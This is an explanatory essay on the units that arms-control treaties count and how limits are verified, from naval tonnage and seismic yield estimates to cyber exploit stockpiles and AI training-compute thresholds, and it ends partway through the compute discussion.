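# Measuring and Verifying Treaty Limits on AI and Cyber Capabilities

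## What must a treaty be able to measure?

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or test. The best-known treaties set numerical limits on physical things, such as warship tonnage, missile launchers, nuclear warheads and the force of test explosions. Artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber operations (attacks and espionage through computer networks) have since become part of military power. As of December 2026, no treaty caps either of them, though the United States and China have begun official talks on AI. A cap needs a quantity to limit, and neither field has an obvious one, because an AI system has no tonnage and a cyber weapon may be a few kilobytes of code.

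Like software, ships and warheads mostly lacked natural units for a treaty to limit. Negotiators invented most of the units and argued over them for years, and the United States once accused the Soviet Union of cheating largely because of a constant in a formula.

### How a numerical limit works

A numerical limit requires a treaty unit, the thing the treaty counts or measures. Real objects rarely fit these units neatly, so the parties also need a counting rule that settles, for example, whether to count a missile in a repair shop or a launcher with no missile in it. Each side then declares what it holds. The other side monitors, partly by national technical means, which are its own satellites, seismometers and other sensors outside the rival's territory, and partly through on-site inspectors where the treaty allows them. If monitoring contradicts the declaration, the parties need a way to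 respond, ranging from correcting a form to withdrawing from the treaty. Verification is the process by which one party uses all this information to judge whether the other is keeping its commitments.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, shows how untidy verification gets in practice. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reviews the record, drawing on a physicist's work for the Senate committee that handled the treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, but there were also problems of little military importance. Its declared data contained errors, which it corrected. Two missiles turned up at a base they should have left. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let Americans x-ray missiles leaving a factory, until the Americans changed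 their procedure.

It was harder to determine which missiles counted as Soviet. The treaty obliged each party to eliminate "its" missiles, but nobody had settled who owned missiles that had been transferred to allies. Before the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its share. American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the missiles that West Germany owned under joint control with the United States.

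### Tons and bombers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total weight of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that five powers could keep: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw a reason to accept a lower limit than the United States: the treaty would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific.

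A warship's displacement, or weight, depends heavily on how much fuel it carries, and the five navies needed different amounts. American ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italian ships worked mostly in the Mediterranean. A limit on loaded weight would have forced the Americans to fit their extra fuel into the same allowance as guns and armour. The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of the ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, points out that no ship was ever in this condition. According to the site, an American ship would still have been weaker than an Italian one of equal treaty tonnage, though by less than under a limit on loaded weight.

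In 1930 the naval powers met again, in London, and agreed on a separate rule for measuring submarines. Under the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a submarine's standard displacement also left out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water, so its tonnage was not directly comparable with a cruiser's.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, used several units of measurement. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* lists each side's limits as 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Article III of the *New START Treaty* counted a missile's warheads by the number of re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) actually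 mounted on it. It counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many the bomber could carry.

The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule and explained its effect. If a state has 50 bombers with ten weapons assigned to each, those 500 weapons count as only 50 toward the limit of 1,550. The state can also put 1,500 warheads on missiles, for a total of 2,000 weapons, without breaking any rule. There was still a case for the rule, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers. Counting loaded weapons would have given a total of about zero, and counting stored ones would have required foreign inspectors in the storage bunkers.

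Missile treaties can limit quantities other than warheads. An earlier treaty, START I of 1991, also capped total throw-weight, the payload that a side's missiles could send towards their targets. The US State Department's *START Treaty* sets that limit at 3,600 metric tons and counts a deployed missile and its launcher as one item. The missiles of 1991 and 2010 were similar, but the negotiators chose to measure different things about them.

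### 150 kilotons at two test sites

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The kiloton seems a purely physical unit, but the choice of 150 was political. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the number to the two leaders and expected something between 100 and 300 kilotons; a threshold that allowed a one-megaton test would have been hard to defend to other countries.

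Even the kiloton had to be defined by convention. "A thousand tons of TNT" was too vague, because measured values for the energy in TNT mostly ranged from 900 to 1,100 calories per gram and "ton" could mean three different units. American scientists therefore fixed the kiloton at 10¹² calories during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union adopted the same definition. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, warned that the two countries might still calculate yields slightly differently, because yield includes only the energy a bomb releases promptly and "promptly" had no generally accepted definition.

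The main difficulty was measuring the yield of Soviet tests. American seismologists had no access to the tests, so they relied on seismic waves from the underground explosions. They took the height of the first compression waves on a seismogram, divided it by the duration of one wave cycle, took the logarithm and added a correction for distance. The average of this value over many stations is the body-wave magnitude, m, which a formula then converts into kilotons. Building such a formula requires data from explosions of known yield. The Americans had data from their own tests in Nevada and some French tests, but very little from Soviet ones.

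Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, set out the published formulas for the two main test sites, with Y as the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk (the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan): m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The constant is larger for Semipalatinsk because of the geology. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the wave energy, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits more of it. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger seismic signal when it is tested in Kazakhstan.

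A Soviet test at exactly the legal limit of 150 kilotons, whose logarithm is 2.176, would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would calculate the logarithm of the yield as (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67. That gives a yield near 470 kilotons, about three times the limit. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.68, which a 44-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would also produce, so without a correction every Soviet test above 44 kilotons would have looked like a breach.

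Other published constants give a similar result. The National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* lists the Russian scientist Adushkin's constants as 3.87 and 0.86 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.77 for the Kazakh site. With these, the lawful test looks like about 420 kilotons, although this extrapolates the Nevada line well past the 150 kilotons for which Adushkin fitted it.

The remedy for this problem was to subtract a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada formula, but the size of the correction was disputed. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) write that studies from the early 1970s had already demonstrated the difference, that the US government did not admit it until 1977, and that officials then chose a correction of 0.2 when the evidence supported at least 0.4. The table applies various corrections to the same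 lawful 150-kiloton test, using the Nevada formula above.

| Correction to the magnitude | Yield the analyst infers | Origin of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 470 kt | Nevada formula as it stands |
| 0.20 | 260 kt | US government, from 1977 |
| 0.35 | 170 kt | Sykes and colleagues, in the Office of Technology Assessment study |
| 0.40 | 150 kt | Gap between the two formulas at 150 kt |
| 0.45 | 130 kt | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk |

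The figures only illustrate what the government saw, since it kept its own constants secret. A change of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. No single correction fits every test, because the gap between the formulas is 0.40 magnitude units at 150 kilotons and 0.47 at 10 kilotons.

Surface waves provided an independent check. They travel along the Earth's crust and largely miss the hot rock under Nevada, so they need no such correction. When Evernden and Marsh compared 33 Soviet tests by both methods, the uncorrected body-wave yields were three to four times too high, which fits the arithmetic above well.

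Random error would remain even with a perfect correction. American estimates in the 1980s were usually said to be accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that 95 times in 100 the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, the range is 75 to 300. If a state tests right at the limit, about half its tests will be measured above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, with a low correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates over 150 kilotons. Roughly the same number of American tests also had best estimates over 150 kilotons when measured in the same way.

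The study's *Executive Summary* explains that random error helps cheats less than it might seem to. A cheat cannot know in advance whether the error will make a given test look larger or smaller, and each further test over the limit makes it more likely that at least one will clearly stand out. Systematic error is more dangerous because it pushes every estimate the same way, in this case towards accusations of cheating.

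In 1987, the Reagan administration reported a "likely violation" of the treaty. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year, describes a committee of six agencies that split three to three over the size of the correction. President Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. Hafemeister believes politics had influenced the process, because a charge of cheating relieved the pressure to join Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

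A method called CORRTEX settled the dispute. Engineers drill a second shaft about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. An error of one metre in the distance shifts the result by about 50 kilotons. The method also puts foreign staff and their equipment at the test site. The two countries tried it at each other's sites in 1988. President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with the treaty's ratification on 11 December of that year, sixteen years after it was signed.

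The yield estimates remained somewhat uncertain. Sykes and colleagues calculated that the six largest tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh, who used a larger correction but slightly different formulas, estimated that five large tests averaged closer to 175. They expected some seismological detail to explain the excess, and thought it hardly mattered because the Soviet Union would have gained no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

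### How good verification has to be

That last remark is close to the standard that American officials used. Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms negotiator, told the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty that effective verification means that if the other side goes beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States can detect it in time to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit (quoted in Hafemeister). In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*, the agency's deputy director applies almost the same test.

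Nitze's standard requires verification to detect significant violations in time to respond, but not to detect every violation. How much hidden cheating a state can tolerate depends on how quickly the cheating produces a military advantage and how quickly the state can respond. A battleship took years to build, so a state that noticed a rival's battleship late could still start building its own. If an advantage could arise in weeks, the same quality of monitoring might be useless. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

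All of these terms are partly matters of judgment. The Office of Technology Assessment held that nobody can call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable without making a value judgment, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable and what the treaty is worth. People who disagree about a rival's motives will also disagree about how much checking is enough, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963 over the number of inspections for a complete nuclear test ban.

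### What a usable unit needs

These cases suggest that a usable unit should track military value, mean the same for both sides, be observable, be hard to game, and stay valid over time. No historical unit fully met all five requirements, but some treaties worked anyway, so the requirements are better treated as matters of degree.

The kiloton was worst as a measure of military value. A modern thermonuclear weapon has a small nuclear charge, the primary, that sets off a larger one. Evernden and Marsh put the primary's yield at about 10 to 20 kilotons and cite a Pentagon official who told Congress that designers could test all their primaries at low yield and remain reasonably confident in the full weapon. A 150-kiloton limit, however accurately verified, did not restrict such tests, and both countries kept developing new warheads under the treaty.

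A uniform measure can treat parties unequally in two ways. The same limit on a warship's loaded weight would have left a navy that needed range with less fighting power. In nuclear testing, the same instrument reading corresponded to different yields at different test sites. Defining weight carefully eased the first problem, while settling the second required access to the other side's test site.

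A limit is much easier to observe when the activity has large physical effects. In 1985 a seismic array in Norway detected a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. The re-entry vehicles on a missile, however, have to be inspected in person because a satellite cannot see under the nose cone. The more closely a unit tracks what a weapon can do, the more measuring it tends to reveal about how the weapon works. Chemical analysis of the debris from a nuclear test gives the yield to within about 10 percent, which is more accurate than any seismometer, but it can require information about the bomb's design.

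States will also game whatever they have agreed to count. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the small carrier *Ryūjō* to fall below the line, and the 1930 treaty had to close the gap. States also cheat outright, as Japan did with its *Mogami* cruisers, which Naval Gazing considers perhaps the worst offenders against the tonnage limits. Nuclear testers could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, by a factor of up to about 70 on the usual assumption, but the largest practical cavity could fully muffle only about 10 kilotons. A unit can still be useful despite some gaming if the trick stops working well below the limit.

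The requirement negotiators most easily forget is that a treaty's measure must stay meaningful over time. In 1922, navies were measured by their battleships. Twenty years later, carrier aircraft were deciding the battles of the Pacific, and comparing battleship tonnage would have revealed little about who was winning, because the relationship between tonnage and naval power had changed.

### What there is to measure in AI and cyber operations

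An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs text or other data through the model, compares the model's predictions (of the next word, for example) with what actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The computing power this uses is called compute. Developers can state the size of a training run as the number of simple arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

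After the main training run, developers train the model further on worked examples, ratings of its answers, or problems with checkable solutions. This stage, called post-training, can considerably change what the model does. Running the finished model to produce outputs, called inference, also takes compute, and a model that gets more of it can often solve harder problems. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of "open-weight" models put this file online for download.

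A treaty could in principle measure the computation used in training, the chips, or what the finished model can do. These measures don't rise and fall together, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less computation. The military value of a floating-point operation (FLOP) therefore changes over time, as that of a ton of battleship did, but faster.

A cyber operation can involve a vulnerability, an exploit and access. Suppose an electricity company uses a remote-login program that fails to check the length of a password. That flaw is a vulnerability. An attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. In this case, it sends an overlong password that makes the server run the attacker's commands. To use the exploit, the attacker needs access, which means reaching a server that runs the flawed version and then finding a way from there to the machines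 that control the power supply. This may take months of quiet preparation.

If the company installs a corrected version of the program, the exploit stops working there, even though nobody has destroyed a weapon and the attacker may not know. If the company does not install it, the attacker can copy the exploit with almost no effort and use it on every other company with the same flaw. Until the last step, an intruder who means to cut the power may do exactly the same things as one who only wants to read the company's files.

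## Can cyber weapons be counted and capped?

If two governments agreed to keep no more than 50 exploits each, both would have to declare their stocks, destroy the surplus and let the other side check. Many specialists who write on cyber arms control doubt that states could do any of this.

In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018), two researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, name four obstacles to cyber arms control: relative strength is hard to measure, the effects of the weapons are uncertain, compliance is hard to monitor, and limits are hard to enforce.

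### The case against a cap

Rivals who agree on a limit usually want to preserve some balance between them, so each needs a rough idea of the other's strength. Warheads and tons of poison gas can at least be counted. According to Borghard and Lonergan, counting doesn't work for cyber weapons, partly because code has no fixed quantity. Whoever deletes a tool can restore it from a copy or write it again. Many tools also lack what Borghard and Lonergan call "universal lethality". A shell damages most things it hits, but an exploit for one make of turbine's control software is useless against a power station that uses another make. Even against the right make, the exploit needs a way into the network.

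A state could disarm by reporting a flaw to the software maker, whose fix disables every copy of the exploit on the machines that receive it. The claim that code cannot be destroyed is therefore slightly too strong. But someone else can report the same flaw at any time, so the state's stock of working exploits can shrink without any decision to disarm.

Borghard and Lonergan think skill may be easier to assess than a stock of exploits. Skill also matters more, because a team that has lost its exploits still knows how to write new ones. But skill is qualitative, which makes it awkward to write into a treaty, and companies and private individuals hold much of it.

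The uncertainty about effects comes from the speed of change. Nuclear weapons took years to develop and rivals could often watch the work, so they had time to amend a treaty or start their own programme. New cyber techniques appear with little or no warning, so an agreement could be obsolete almost as soon as it was signed. The Washington Naval Treaty had the same problem with aircraft carriers, but that problem took about twenty years to become clear.

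Monitoring is harder still because people can write malicious software almost anywhere. Inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, which no government would allow. They would also learn which vulnerabilities their hosts had found. Rogers (2010), in *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a paper for the US Air War College, adds that inspectors could take home ideas for weapons of their own, so verification might start an arms race.

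The alternative is national technical means. A satellite can photograph a missile base without touching it, but the nearest cyber equivalent is to break into the rival's networks. Suppose American officers entered a Russian defence network only to check how many exploits it held. A Russian administrator who discovered them would see a hidden program with full control of a machine, able to copy or erase files. Borghard and Lonergan point out that the administrator may be unable to tell treaty monitoring from ordinary spying or preparation for an attack. Russia might then escalate, leading to the kind of crisis the treaty was supposed to prevent.

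A state that caught a rival cheating, perhaps months later, would still have to respond. It would need enough confidence in its evidence to act, and it would have to persuade the other parties to the treaty, some of whom could not check the evidence themselves. Retaliation in kind requires access to suitable targets, which the state may not have at that moment. Economic or military punishment is hard to match to damage that exists only on computers.

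This last argument fits a ban on attacks better than a cap on stocks. If a state learned that its rival held 80 exploits under a limit of 50, it could protest, build more of its own or leave the treaty, all without a carefully proportioned cyberattack. Monitoring is a more serious obstacle to a cap than enforcement, because learning about the 80 exploits would be harder than responding to them.

Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, argues in Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)* that any limit on destructive tools would also restrict espionage, because spies and attackers break in by the same technical methods. He thinks it highly unlikely that any state would accept this, because cyber espionage is so productive. Rogers compares such tools to the software office administrators use to manage computers remotely. With the right privileges,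 the same program can be used to monitor a computer or break it. A state that wanted to evade a cap could call its weapons intelligence equipment, which no treaty regulates.

Lin also doubts that a cap would calm a cyber arms race the way caps calmed the nuclear one. Nuclear powers built more warheads partly because their rivals did, so each could gain from a joint limit. But states collect as many undisclosed vulnerabilities as they can find, however many their rivals have, and one state's exploits do not protect it from another's.

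### Exploits and the flaws behind them

The exploit is still the obvious candidate for a treaty unit, and there is some public evidence about what a stock of exploits looks like. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group that the study calls BUSBY, and all of them relied on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly available fix. Ablon and Bogart believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold, although it comes from a single source.

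Ablon and Bogart analysed how long exploits lasted much as a medical researcher analyses the survival of patients. They measured each exploit's life from when BUSBY's researchers found the flaw until the flaw became public. Many of the flaws were still not public when the study ended, so they fitted a survival curve to a sample of 127 exploits, assuming a constant risk of disclosure. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software reliably predicted which exploits would last.

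A state would have trouble declaring the size of such a stock, because it might not know how many of its exploits were still secret. A software maker can fix a flaw without announcing it. Some flaws are what Ablon and Bogart call "immortal", because they sit in programs whose makers no longer issue fixes. Others remain only in old versions of a program, which some targets may still use. One exploit may also chain several vulnerabilities together. If one becomes public, the whole exploit is compromised, but its developers may restore it by substituting another flaw. Negotiators would then have to decide whether the result was a new weapon or a repaired one.

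A counting rule can be useful without being exact, as was the one that treated a bomber with ten weapons as one warhead. A bigger problem is that one exploit can be worth far more than another. In another RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* (2023), Tierney, Wilson and colleagues collected data on 233 vulnerabilities, most of which attackers had used. They estimated how long each was usable by measuring the time from the last major software update before its discovery to the release of a fix. The average was 73 days for web development software and 1,115 days for the systems that run company networks and email, though the second figure is based on only ten cases. A treaty could therefore count two exploits equally even if one remained usable about fifteen times as long as the other.

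Both averages are well below the 6.9 years in the earlier study, probably because every flaw in the Marine Corps data was already known and patched, while Ablon and Bogart's estimate allowed for exploits that nobody else had yet found.

A treaty could count undisclosed vulnerabilities instead, so that five exploits for the same flaw would count once. That would avoid some double counting, but it would include flaws that nobody can turn into a useful attack. A state that truthfully declared zero undisclosed vulnerabilities could still do a great deal of harm, because attackers can manage without secret flaws. Ablon and Bogart note that most attacks use vulnerabilities that are already public, against machines whose owners have not installed the fix. Nearly a million machines were still infected with a program called Conficker six years after a fix for it came out. Other intruders send an email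 that appears to come from a colleague and wait for someone to give away confidential information.

The common description of a zero-day exploit as a "one-shot weapon" is accurate only for targets that install fixes promptly. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) use the phrase in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* because an attack reveals the flaw and allows defenders to close it. The exploit keeps working against targets that have not installed the fix.

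It would also be hard to decide who owns a weapon, as it was when the United States discovered SS-23 missiles in East Germany. Private teams and brokers sell exploits to governments, and Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable exploit for almost any target. A state could stay under its limit by leaving extra exploits with a supplier until it needed them.

### How quickly a stock comes back

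A cap on stocks has little effect if the parties can rebuild them before anyone notices. Ablon and Bogart had development times for 159 of the BUSBY exploits, measured from the discovery of a flaw to a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, about a tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days.

Take a state that destroys 50 exploits under a treaty but keeps ten teams of developers. If each team builds one exploit every 22 days, the ten teams replace the whole stock in five rounds, or 110 days. More generally:

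days to restore the stock = (exploits destroyed ÷ number of teams) × (days to find a flaw + days to build the exploit)

The figure of 110 days assumes that the teams have already found flaws to exploit. Ablon and Bogart had no data on how long that search takes, but people in the business told them that it generally takes longer than building the exploit. The search times in the table are only assumptions. Using the median development time also makes the teams look faster than they are, because the median doesn't reflect how long the slowest exploits took. The study's chart of development times implies an average of roughly 45 days, but this includes some idle time, because developers sometimes put an exploit aside for months.

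| Days to find each flaw | Days to build each exploit | Days for ten teams to restore 50 exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flaws already in hand) | 22 | 110 |
| 0 (flaws already in hand) | 45 | 225 |
| 22 | 22 | 220 |
| 66 | 22 | 440 |

Nitze's standard requires detecting a significant violation in time to respond. Four months might be enough, and fifteen months probably would be, if the other side saw the rebuilding begin. But ten teams would do that work at their desks, with no shipyard or test site for the other side to watch.

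A treaty that capped exploits also could not simply disband the teams that develop them. At an average life of 6.9 years, a stock of 50 exploits loses about seven a year. Ablon and Bogart's other measure is lower, with outsiders finding and disclosing about 5.7 percent of the stock in a typical year, or roughly three exploits in 50. Either way, a state allowed 50 exploits would need developers to replace the losses, and those developers could also expand the stock to 100.

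### People and money

Since production matters so much, a treaty might limit the number of people who produce cyber weapons. The 2011 Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, provided for a yearly exchange of military staff numbers, unit locations and defence budgets (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018, *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*), but it set no limit on cyber staff.

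A headcount would count a beginner and an expert equally. Ablon and Bogart observe that someone who specialises in Apple's phone software has ready-made building blocks and may finish an exploit much sooner than a newcomer. Many of the same people also look for flaws to fix them, so a limit that reduced their number would weaken a country's defences. Official staff lists would also omit groups outside the government that follow its strategic direction, the "cyber mercenaries" that Rogers raises as a possibility.

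Budgets can at least be measured in a common unit, money. Tierney and colleagues modelled what the US Marine Corps would have to spend to keep at least five cyber tools working at all times for five years. Because tools keep expiring, the Corps would have to develop 20 a year, or 100 in all. The estimated cost ran from about $125 million to $375 million, depending on how complex the tools were and how long they lasted. If tools lasted only until the next minor software update, the Corps would need 200 of them, which would cost about $625 million for the most complex kind.

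Five working tools could cost anywhere from $125 million to $625 million. These estimates are rough, partly because they rely on prices that Zerodium, an exploit broker, advertised publicly. But they were meant to advise the buyer, and the range was still this wide. A rival that saw only a state's total spending could hardly work out how many weapons it had bought, even if the state reported the total honestly and moved none of the spending into its intelligence budget. Staff numbers and budgets may help rank national cyber power, but they measure weapons too indirectly to serve as treaty units.

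### AI and the supply of flaws

Both attackers and defenders can now use AI to search software for flaws, which makes any count of flaws harder to interpret. Attackers are known to have used only a small share of the flaws that become public, so a longer list isn't necessarily more dangerous. If a treaty capped the number of flaws each state could hold, a state could fill its quota with valuable ones. It could also declare thousands of worthless ones and then give them up as a concession.

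Public records of flaws don't show a state's secret stock, but AI affects that stock too, because a newly recorded flaw may already have been somebody's secret. The more flaws defenders find with AI, the less time a secret exploit is likely to last. States can use the same methods to find replacements. Ablon and Bogart's data stop in 2016, before these changes, so exploits may now last much less than 6.9 years on average and take much less than 22 days to build. Nobody has published a comparable study of a more recent stock.

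If both changes continue, the number of exploits a state holds will become a steadily worse guide to how many it could hold a month later. Suppose AI cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit for it to five days. Ten teams could then replace 50 exploits in 25 days. Counting staff would also become less useful, because AI would do part of their work. A treaty could try to limit the hacking ability of the AI systems themselves, but that would require tests of skill instead of a count.

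### The example of nuclear monitoring

These difficulties could all be temporary. Maurer argues in *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018) that nuclear arms control also looked hopeless at first. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control or regulate the mining, processing and use of uranium worldwide, because it saw no other way to detect cheating. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

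The methods used to verify nuclear arms control took decades to develop. American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. In 1958, American and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva worked out a plan to detect suspicious events with seismometers and send inspectors only to those places. The first attempts to send television pictures from satellites produced only a blur, so the CIA turned to cameras whose film came back to earth by parachute. Governments also had to create new organisations to run the satellites and interpret the pictures. In *What does cyber arms control look like?*, Futter (2020) similarly points out that nuclear arms control once seemed unpromising, but thinks that limits on warheads, launchers and missile ranges translate badly to cyber weapons.

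Maurer's history is good evidence that states may eventually be able to verify things they cannot verify now. It is a weaker answer to Borghard and Lonergan, because it does not identify anything that a cyber sensor could detect. Better instruments solved the nuclear verification problem because there was already a signal to detect. A nuclear explosion unavoidably shakes the ground, and a missile silo is too big to hide from a camera. A stored exploit emits no signal, and its developers usually design it to attract as little attention as possible when used.

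The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the most useful precedent in Maurer's account. Some American scientists doubted that seismometers would detect small underground tests, and Soviet leaders resisted the inspections that Washington wanted. The parties therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in the oceans and in space, where American leaders thought radiation sensors could detect them. In cyber operations, damage is the easiest thing to observe, such as a power cut or a hospital whose computers have stopped working. A cyber treaty that also fitted its limits to the available monitoring would probably ban certain uses but not the tools themselves.

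### Technical proposals

Reinhold and Reuter, who have spent years looking for something in cyberspace that a treaty could measure, accept most of the sceptics' case. In their chapter on arms control, they write that established methods will not work where they depend on limiting numbers of weapons, telling defensive tools from offensive ones, or practical monitoring. *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023), an interview study with experts, also concludes that the nature of cyberspace still hinders verifiable arms control. But in *Verification in Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) see one advantage over older fields, which is that people made cyberspace and can therefore change its technical rules.

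One of Reinhold and Reuter's proposals is to classify software by technical properties that an examiner can measure before an attack. Some writers instead define a cyber weapon by its target, its purpose and the damage its user intended, but these become clear only after an attack, too late for a preventive limit. States have already agreed on one definition based roughly on technical properties. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. The term covers programs designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections and then either extract or alter data or make the computer run instructions supplied from outside.

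The Wassenaar definition partly solves the problem of what to count. It does not overcome Lin's objection in Lawfare, because it covers both spying and destructive tools, and an agreed definition would not help an inspector find the code.

In a 2024 book, Reinhold also describes how a state could prove it was not involved in a cyber conflict. This would help with attribution, since an innocent state could clear its name without waiting for the victim to identify the real attacker. It would do little to verify a cap, because a state that took no part in any attack could still hold 500 exploits.

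A third idea in Reinhold's book, the mutual reduction of vulnerability stockpiles, comes closest to disarmament. *ExTRUST* (2023) sets out a system for doing this between states that do not trust each other. It uses multi-party computation, a kind of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their data to one another. Suppose one state holds vulnerabilities A, B and C, and another holds C, D and E. Each enters a coded identifier for every vulnerability it holds. Both learn that they share C, but neither learns anything about the other's remaining vulnerabilities.

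Each state now knows that its rival can use Flaw C, so both have a reason to report it to the software maker and have it fixed. Fixing the flaw answers the complaint that nobody can destroy code. It also avoids the worst of the monitoring problem, because no inspector has to enter anyone's network and outsiders can see that the fix has been released.

The system proposed in *ExTRUST* depends on both states giving the same flaw the same identifier. Identifiers that are too vague will make different flaws match, while ones that are too exact may prevent two descriptions of the same flaw from matching. *ExTRUST* also acknowledges that the technical security requirements could weaken the political incentive to take part.

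The number of shared flaws may be small, too. Ablon and Bogart compared BUSBY's finds with public disclosures and found an overlap of 5.7 percent over a year and about 40 percent over 14 years. They had no figures for the overlap between two states, which they thought could be higher or lower. If it were 6 percent, two states with 100 flaws each would lose six and keep 94. Each state could also leave its most valuable flaws off the list without the other being able to tell.

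## Can AI be limited by the computation used in training?

Unlike a stored exploit, which gives off no signal, a large AI training run occupies thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks, and uses a great deal of electricity. Partly because of this physical footprint, training computation is the most developed proposal for a unit in which to set treaty limits on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, known as a FLOP threshold.

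*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, lists other advantages of using computation as the measure. Every modern model needs computation for training, the amount is an objective number, and developers can estimate it before they start. Training that uses more computation also costs more, so a threshold can exempt universities and small companies.

A developer can calculate how much computation a planned training run will use and keep it under a limit. This matters most to people who fear that a model could be dangerous as soon as it exists, because a limit on what a model can do takes effect only after somebody has trained and tested the model.

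### Counting the operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the chips multiply each weight in use by another number and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total for a training run is therefore roughly:

C = 6ND

The computation used to train a model can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of weights (parameters) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (1.67 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁴ FLOP.

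The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure 18 times as high.

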